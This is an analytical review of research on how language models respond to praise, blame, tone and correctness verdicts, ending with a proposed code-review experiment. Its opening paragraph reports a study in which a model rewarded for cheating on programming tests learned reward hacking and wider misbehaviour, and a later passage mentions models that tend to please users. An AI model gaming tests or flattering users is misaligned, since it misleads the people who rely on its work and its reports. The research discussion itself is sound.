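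The prompt also affects what a model learns from an informative reward. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that a model rewarded for cheating on programming tests learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. When the training prompts said that cheating was acceptable, a technique known as inoculation prompting, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour mostly disappeared. The model may have interpreted the reward as permission to cheat when the prompt allowed it, and as encouragement to be dishonest otherwise. But it need not have drawn any conclusion about what its trainers wanted. The prompt changes the text that comes before the cheating, so training may simply have strengthened a different habit, such as cheating when told that it is allowed. To show that the model treated the reward as evidence, researchers would need a further test, such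 as changing what it knew about the source of the reward while keeping its instructions the same.

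## Praise, blame and tone in prompts to language models

When a user types "that's wrong" into a chat, the model's weights stay the same. The comment becomes part of the text the model reads before it writes its next reply. So the model could in principle interpret the comment, unlike a reward in training, just as the learner in the code-review case interprets "Bad".

### What a bare verdict rules out

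If a model is 50% confident in its answer and the user's verdicts are always right, "That is incorrect" gives the model one bit of information, but only about whether that answer is right. On a multiple-choice question with four equally likely options, learning that one is wrong raises each of the others from 25% to 33%. On an open-ended mathematics problem, the same verdict rules out only one number.

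Zhang and colleagues found that only about 2% of a model's individual revisions were correct after it read "The generated solution is incorrect", compared with 36% after step-by-step critiques. They explain the difference with a counting argument. Suppose a solution has ten steps, with four options at each step and only one of them right. There are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible solutions, and a learner who hears only "incorrect" may have to try nearly all of them. A learner who is told the first wrong step each time needs at most four tries per step, or 40 in total.

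Each failed attempt under bare rewards rules out one solution, so it provides some information, although Zhang and colleagues describe such attempts as carrying "zero-information". The learner gains very little from the verdict because almost any attempt would have been wrong, so she could have predicted it.

Their experiment also suggests that a model can fail to use information it has. The model did no better when the critique also gave the correct final answer, although a rational learner who only had to state the answer would have got every question right. So a comment may be informative even if a model doesn't respond to it.

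### What "wonderful" can add

Praise can also be evidence about what the user wants next. Suppose a model answers a programming question with a short function and one line of explanation, and the user replies, "Wonderful. Now write one that finds the largest number." The praise gives the model some reason to keep its next answer short, even if the first function had already passed its tests.

A model that behaves differently after praise than after blame may therefore have inferred something about whether its work is correct, or about the user, such as her preferences or how much the task matters to her. It may also have inferred neither. Models learn from human writing, in which insults and compliments tend to come before different kinds of text, so a model might write worse answers after an insult simply because people often do.

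A learned association with tone could count as inference too, since the model uses the tone to predict what comes next. The practical difference is whether facts about the source matter. A model that inferred from "Bad" that its code is broken should drop that conclusion on learning that a coin flip chose the word, whereas the effect of a learned association should remain.

### Tone before there is anything to judge

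In much of the research on tone, polite or rude words come before the question, when the model hasn't produced any work yet, so they can't be evidence about whether its answer is correct. They may still suggest something about the user or the difficulty of the question.

In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) gave 1,446 multiple-choice exam questions to GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. Each model answered every question ten times with no preface, ten times after "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?", and ten times after "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?"

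Tone made little difference. The researchers compared the three versions for each model in each of six subjects, which gives 54 comparisons. Only four were statistically significant, and one would expect two or three by chance even if tone had no effect. The largest difference was on philosophy questions, where Llama 4 Scout scored 3.2 percentage points lower after the insult than with no prefix. Accuracy was lower after the insult in 27 of the 36 comparisons that involved it, so the insult may have had a small effect. But many of those comparisons share the same answers, which makes them weaker evidence than 36 independent comparisons would be.

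In *Mind Your Tone* (2026), Dobariya and Kumar found larger effects in some models. They asked 570 exam questions in seven tones, including flattery and threats, and averaged accuracy over ten runs. The table shows five of the tones.

| Model | Flattery | Very polite | No prefix | Very rude | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.8% | 81.0% | 81.3% | 81.2% | 79.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.8% | 90.0% | 89.4% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
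| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5% | 72.6% | 70.9% | 67.0% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.1% | 80.3% | 82.4% | 78.0% | 71.2% |

Both flattery and threats lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and GPT-5-nano, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did best after threats. These results don't look like a response to valence, because accuracy would fall steadily from flattery to threats if pleasant words helped and unpleasant ones hurt.

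The 1.3-point advantage of threats for Gemini 2.5 Flash amounts to seven or eight questions out of 570. It was consistent over repeated runs, but the runs used the same questions, so it might not appear with others. An advantage for rudeness that Dobariya and Kumar reported earlier nearly disappeared when they tested for it again. In 2025 they reported that GPT-4o answered 84.8% of 50 questions correctly when the prompts were very rude and 80.8% when they were very polite. When they tested GPT-4o on a 50-question set again in February 2026, the averages were 82.6% and 82.2%.

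The prefixes also changed more than tone. The flattery included the claim that the model is "never wrong", and one of the threats included "I have little confidence in you". Such remarks might suggest that a question is easy or hard, or that the user wants agreement. The neutral version had no prefix, so any difference from it could come from adding a sentence, whatever its tone. A better control would be a dull sentence of the same length, such as "This question is from a set of exam questions."

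Dobariya and Kumar suggest that tone may change how much a model reasons, and they report that Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's response times varied by up to 40% between tones. They acknowledge that this explanation is speculative. Even if it is right, the accuracy figures don't show whether a model reasons for longer because it has inferred that the user cares about the answer or because it has learned to associate threats with longer reasoning.

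Some changes of "tone" are changes in what the user claims to believe. In *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly — Until It Doesn't*, Bardol (2025) put 52 questions to GPT-4, each in three versions. For example, Bardol asked neutrally whether coffee improves concentration, called this obvious in the positive version, and called it dubious in the negative one. By GPT-4's own rating, 50% of its answers to the positive versions were affirmative, compared with 15% for the neutral ones. The positive wording revealed the user's opinion, so a model that tends to please users could be responding to that opinion and not to the user's mood. The study is weak evidence because GPT-4 answered each version only once and rated its own answers, and because the paper's text is inconsistent with its tables.

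### Encouragement, money and threats

Encouraging words can change a model's self-rated motivation without improving its work. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, tested five models on 1,305 tasks, from writing stories to counting to a billion. They put one of ten motivational or discouraging prefixes, or none, before each task. The models rated their motivation from 1 to 100 in one conversation and attempted the task in another, and GPT-4o scored the attempts from 1 to 7. The table gives averages over the five models for some of the prefixes.

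| Prefix | Reported motivation before the task | Judged performance | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2 | 5.41 | 541 |
| Encouragement | 83.9 | 5.34 | 521 |
| A $1,000 reward | 82.4 | 5.22 | 523 |
| Punishment | 87.4 | 4.87 | 411 |
| The task is futile | 68.1 | 5.16 | 465 |
| The task is meaningless | 55.5 | 5.00 | 381 |

None of the ten prefixes raised average performance. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash that it was in a competition was the only one of the 50 combinations of model and prefix that significantly improved performance. Threats of punishment raised reported motivation by 12 points but lowered performance more than any other prefix did, including the two meant to discourage.

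Nahum and colleagues conclude that motivation organises the models' behaviour, partly because models did better on tasks for which they reported more motivation (a correlation of 0.33). But the tasks included 169 that required physical actions and 70 that a model ought to refuse. A model may both report low motivation for such tasks and score badly on them because it can't or shouldn't do them. When the researchers changed reported motivation directly, performance didn't rise and fall with it.

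The prefixes had a clearer effect on which tasks the models chose. When choosing between two tasks, a model picked one labelled futile only 12.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It picked one with a $1,000 reward 81% of the time. Nahum and colleagues assigned the same prefixes to all kinds of tasks, and argue that the effects must therefore come from the motivational framing.

This argument doesn't account for the content of the prefixes. The futility prefix includes the statement "This task is likely too difficult for you", and a model that believed it would have a good reason to choose the other task. The model doesn't know that the experimenters attached the warning regardless of difficulty. Similarly, the offer of money suggests which task the user cares about. So the choices are consistent with inference about the task or the user, as well as with a learned association between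 rewards and eagerness. None of the prefixes was a verdict on finished work, so the study can't show whether models infer correctness from praise.

### Praise and anger after a first draft

In *How Human Is AI?* (2026), Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges tested something closer to ordinary feedback by having people respond to a model's work. Participants used GPT-4o to draft a public statement for a toy company whose product had made children ill, then asked it twice for improvements. Some stayed neutral, while others praised the model and told it to feel proud, blamed it and told it to feel ashamed, or expressed anger. Four people who didn't know which tone each participant had used rated the improvement from 1 to 5.

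| Tone | Average improvement | Compared with neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.84 | |
| Blame | 3.32 | Not significant (p = 0.257) |
| Anger | 3.53 | Significant (p = 0.036) |
| Praise | 3.70 | Significant (p = 0.007) |

Praise has a fairly large advantage over a neutral tone, about two thirds of a standard deviation. Its advantage over blame is less certain. Bernays and colleagues report no test of it, but judging by the precision of their other comparisons, it is only about one and a half times its standard error. That precision is probably overstated, because the tests seem to treat each participant's two requests as independent. The analysis of GPT-4o's responses also covers only 131 of the 200 participants, mostly because 64 of the others hadn't followed the instructions.

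GPT-4o improved its work more after praise or anger than after a neutral tone. If it had responded mainly to whether the tone was positive or negative, praise and anger should have had opposite effects. Perhaps any strong emotion is a sign that the user cares about the result, or perhaps emotional requests tend to come before more thorough rewriting in the text that models learn from.

The model may also infer the quality of its draft from the praise or anger. Praise could lead it to keep what works and polish it, anger could lead it to start again, and raters might count both as improvement. The participants wrote their own messages, so those who expressed an emotion may also have given more useful instructions. Bernays and colleagues controlled for message length but not for what people asked the model to change, so their data are consistent with all three explanations.

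They also asked GPT-4o whether the company should warn its customers if the warning might destroy the company. According to the abstract, anger made the model put less weight on the company's interests. But according to the results section, blame had that effect, and anger made the model put less weight on the public's interests. The overall differences between tones narrowly missed statistical significance, so this part of the study supports no firm conclusion.

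### True and spurious verdicts

A better way to test whether models use verdicts as information is to keep the same messages but attach them to the wrong answers. Jiang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-7B in *TR-ICRL*. For each test question, their program finds similar questions, and the model answers each of them in eight separate conversations. The program treats the most common answer as correct. If the answer in a conversation matches it, the program replies "Well done! Your answer is correct." Otherwise it replies that the answer is wrong and tells the model to find the reason for the mistake. The model then comments on its own answer. After up to ten such rounds, it answers the test question, and the program takes a vote across the eight conversations to choose the final answer.

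These verdicts come entirely from the model's own answers, but they can still be informative because each conversation contains only one of the eight answers, and the verdict adds information about the other seven.

The model's accuracy in mathematics stayed between 70% and 71.5% with real verdicts and was generally below 69% with spurious ones, although the two were about equal after nine rounds. The gap was larger on questions that require specialist knowledge. Even with spurious verdicts, the model did better than with no feedback.

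Jiang and colleagues offer several reasons for this last result. They argue that on easy questions, the model reaches the same answer even if it is wrongly asked to reconsider, and that on questions it always gets wrong, a spurious message can still be correct criticism and prompt it to think again. The second reason depends on how they produced the spurious messages, which they don't explain. If they reversed every verdict, many wrong answers would have received "Well done", whereas if they chose verdicts at random, about half of the wrong answers would have received accurate criticism.

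A simpler explanation is that the procedure helps whatever the verdicts are. The reported gain on MATH-500 implies that the model scored about 61% without the procedure. A comparison method that made 16 attempts at each question, with no reward messages, reached 69.6%. Combining several attempts may therefore account for most of the improvement, including that seen with spurious verdicts. To test this, the researchers would need to run the same rounds and vote with a neutral message such as "Answer received."

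Even the real verdicts were sometimes poor evidence. On AIME 2024, a set of very hard problems, the most common answer was right only 16.6% of the time, but Jiang and colleagues report that 71.7% of the verdicts were accurate. They call this a "lucky reward", because two wrong answers usually differ, and the program then correctly marks one of them as wrong. But if about 8% of the model's individual answers were right, as in its unaided attempts, a program that marked every answer wrong would have been accurate 92% of the time and given the model no information. On the same assumption, "Well done!" could have raised the probability that an answer was right from 8% to at most 22%.

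Of the studies described here, this one gives the best evidence of inference about correctness. The real and spurious conditions used the same two messages, so tone alone can't easily explain the difference between them. However, the proportion of praise may have differed between the conditions. The model also had to explain mistakes in answers that may have been right, and those false explanations could have misled it later. Only the negative message included an instruction to review the answer, so comparing praise with blame in this experiment would mix the effects of valence, verdict and instruction.

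### A test on the code-review case

None of these studies told the model that its feedback was random, varied the stated reliability of the evaluator, or conveyed the same information in different tones. An experiment based on the code-review case could do all three without retraining a model.

The researchers would first need to find functions that the model has written and thinks have about a 50% chance of working. A bug like a loop that misses the last number in a list would be too easy, since a current model would probably notice it at once. Half of the functions should work. In a fresh conversation for each trial, the model would read "Good" or "Bad", with a statement about where the word came from. It would then estimate the probability that its function works, revise the function if it saw a need, and write another function for the same reviewer.

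The table shows what each reading predicts. A careful reviewer is right about the code nine times out of ten, and her verdicts also reflect whether she likes its style. In the fourth row, she uses K for "Good" and M for "Bad", and the model knows this.

| Source of the word | Inference about correctness | Inference about the user | Learned association with tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A careful reviewer | 90% confident after "Good", 10% after "Bad" | Keeps the style of the function after "Good", changes it after "Bad" | "Good" and "Bad" have different effects |
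| A coin toss | 50% after either word | Same style after either word | Same difference as with the careful reviewer |
| A careful reviewer who has swapped the two words | 10% after "Good", 90% after "Bad" | Changes the style after "Good", keeps it after "Bad" | Same difference as with the careful reviewer |
| A careful reviewer who uses K and M | 90% after K, 10% after M | Keeps the style after K, changes it after M | No difference between K and M |
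| A careful reviewer, after tests have proved that the function works | Near 100% after either word | Keeps the style after "Good", changes it after "Bad" | Same difference as with the careful reviewer |

More than one explanation may be partly right, so the sizes of the effects matter. Suppose the model's confidence is 60 points higher after "Good" than after "Bad" when a careful reviewer chose the word, and 10 points higher when a coin chose it. The 10-point gap might come from an association with tone, or from the model treating the word as somewhat informative despite the coin. The researchers could check by replacing "Good" and "Bad" with the letters K and M and again having a coin choose. A gap should still appear if the model treats the coin's choice as informative, but it should disappear if the model was responding to tone.

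The model might also treat the statement about the coin as a hint to ignore the word. To guard against this, the researchers could describe reviewers who are right 50%, 60%, 75% and 90% of the time. A model that starts at 50% and follows Bayes' rule should report exactly those figures after "Good". There would be no reason to expect 60% or 75% from a model that merely ignores feedback when given such a hint.

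Researchers should use many ways of expressing approval and disapproval, because we can learn little about tone in general from a result that depends on one phrase. They would also need about 1,100 working functions in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 25% in how often a model rewrites working code. They would need fewer if they used the same functions in every condition.

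Researchers should measure what a model does as well as the probabilities it reports, since Nahum and colleagues found that reported motivation and performance could move in opposite directions. Suppose a coin flip decides whether a model is told "Good" or "Bad" about its code. The model might correctly report that its confidence is still 50%, yet rewrite working code more often after "Bad" than after "Good". Its stated belief would follow Bayes' rule, but its revisions would depend on the tone.
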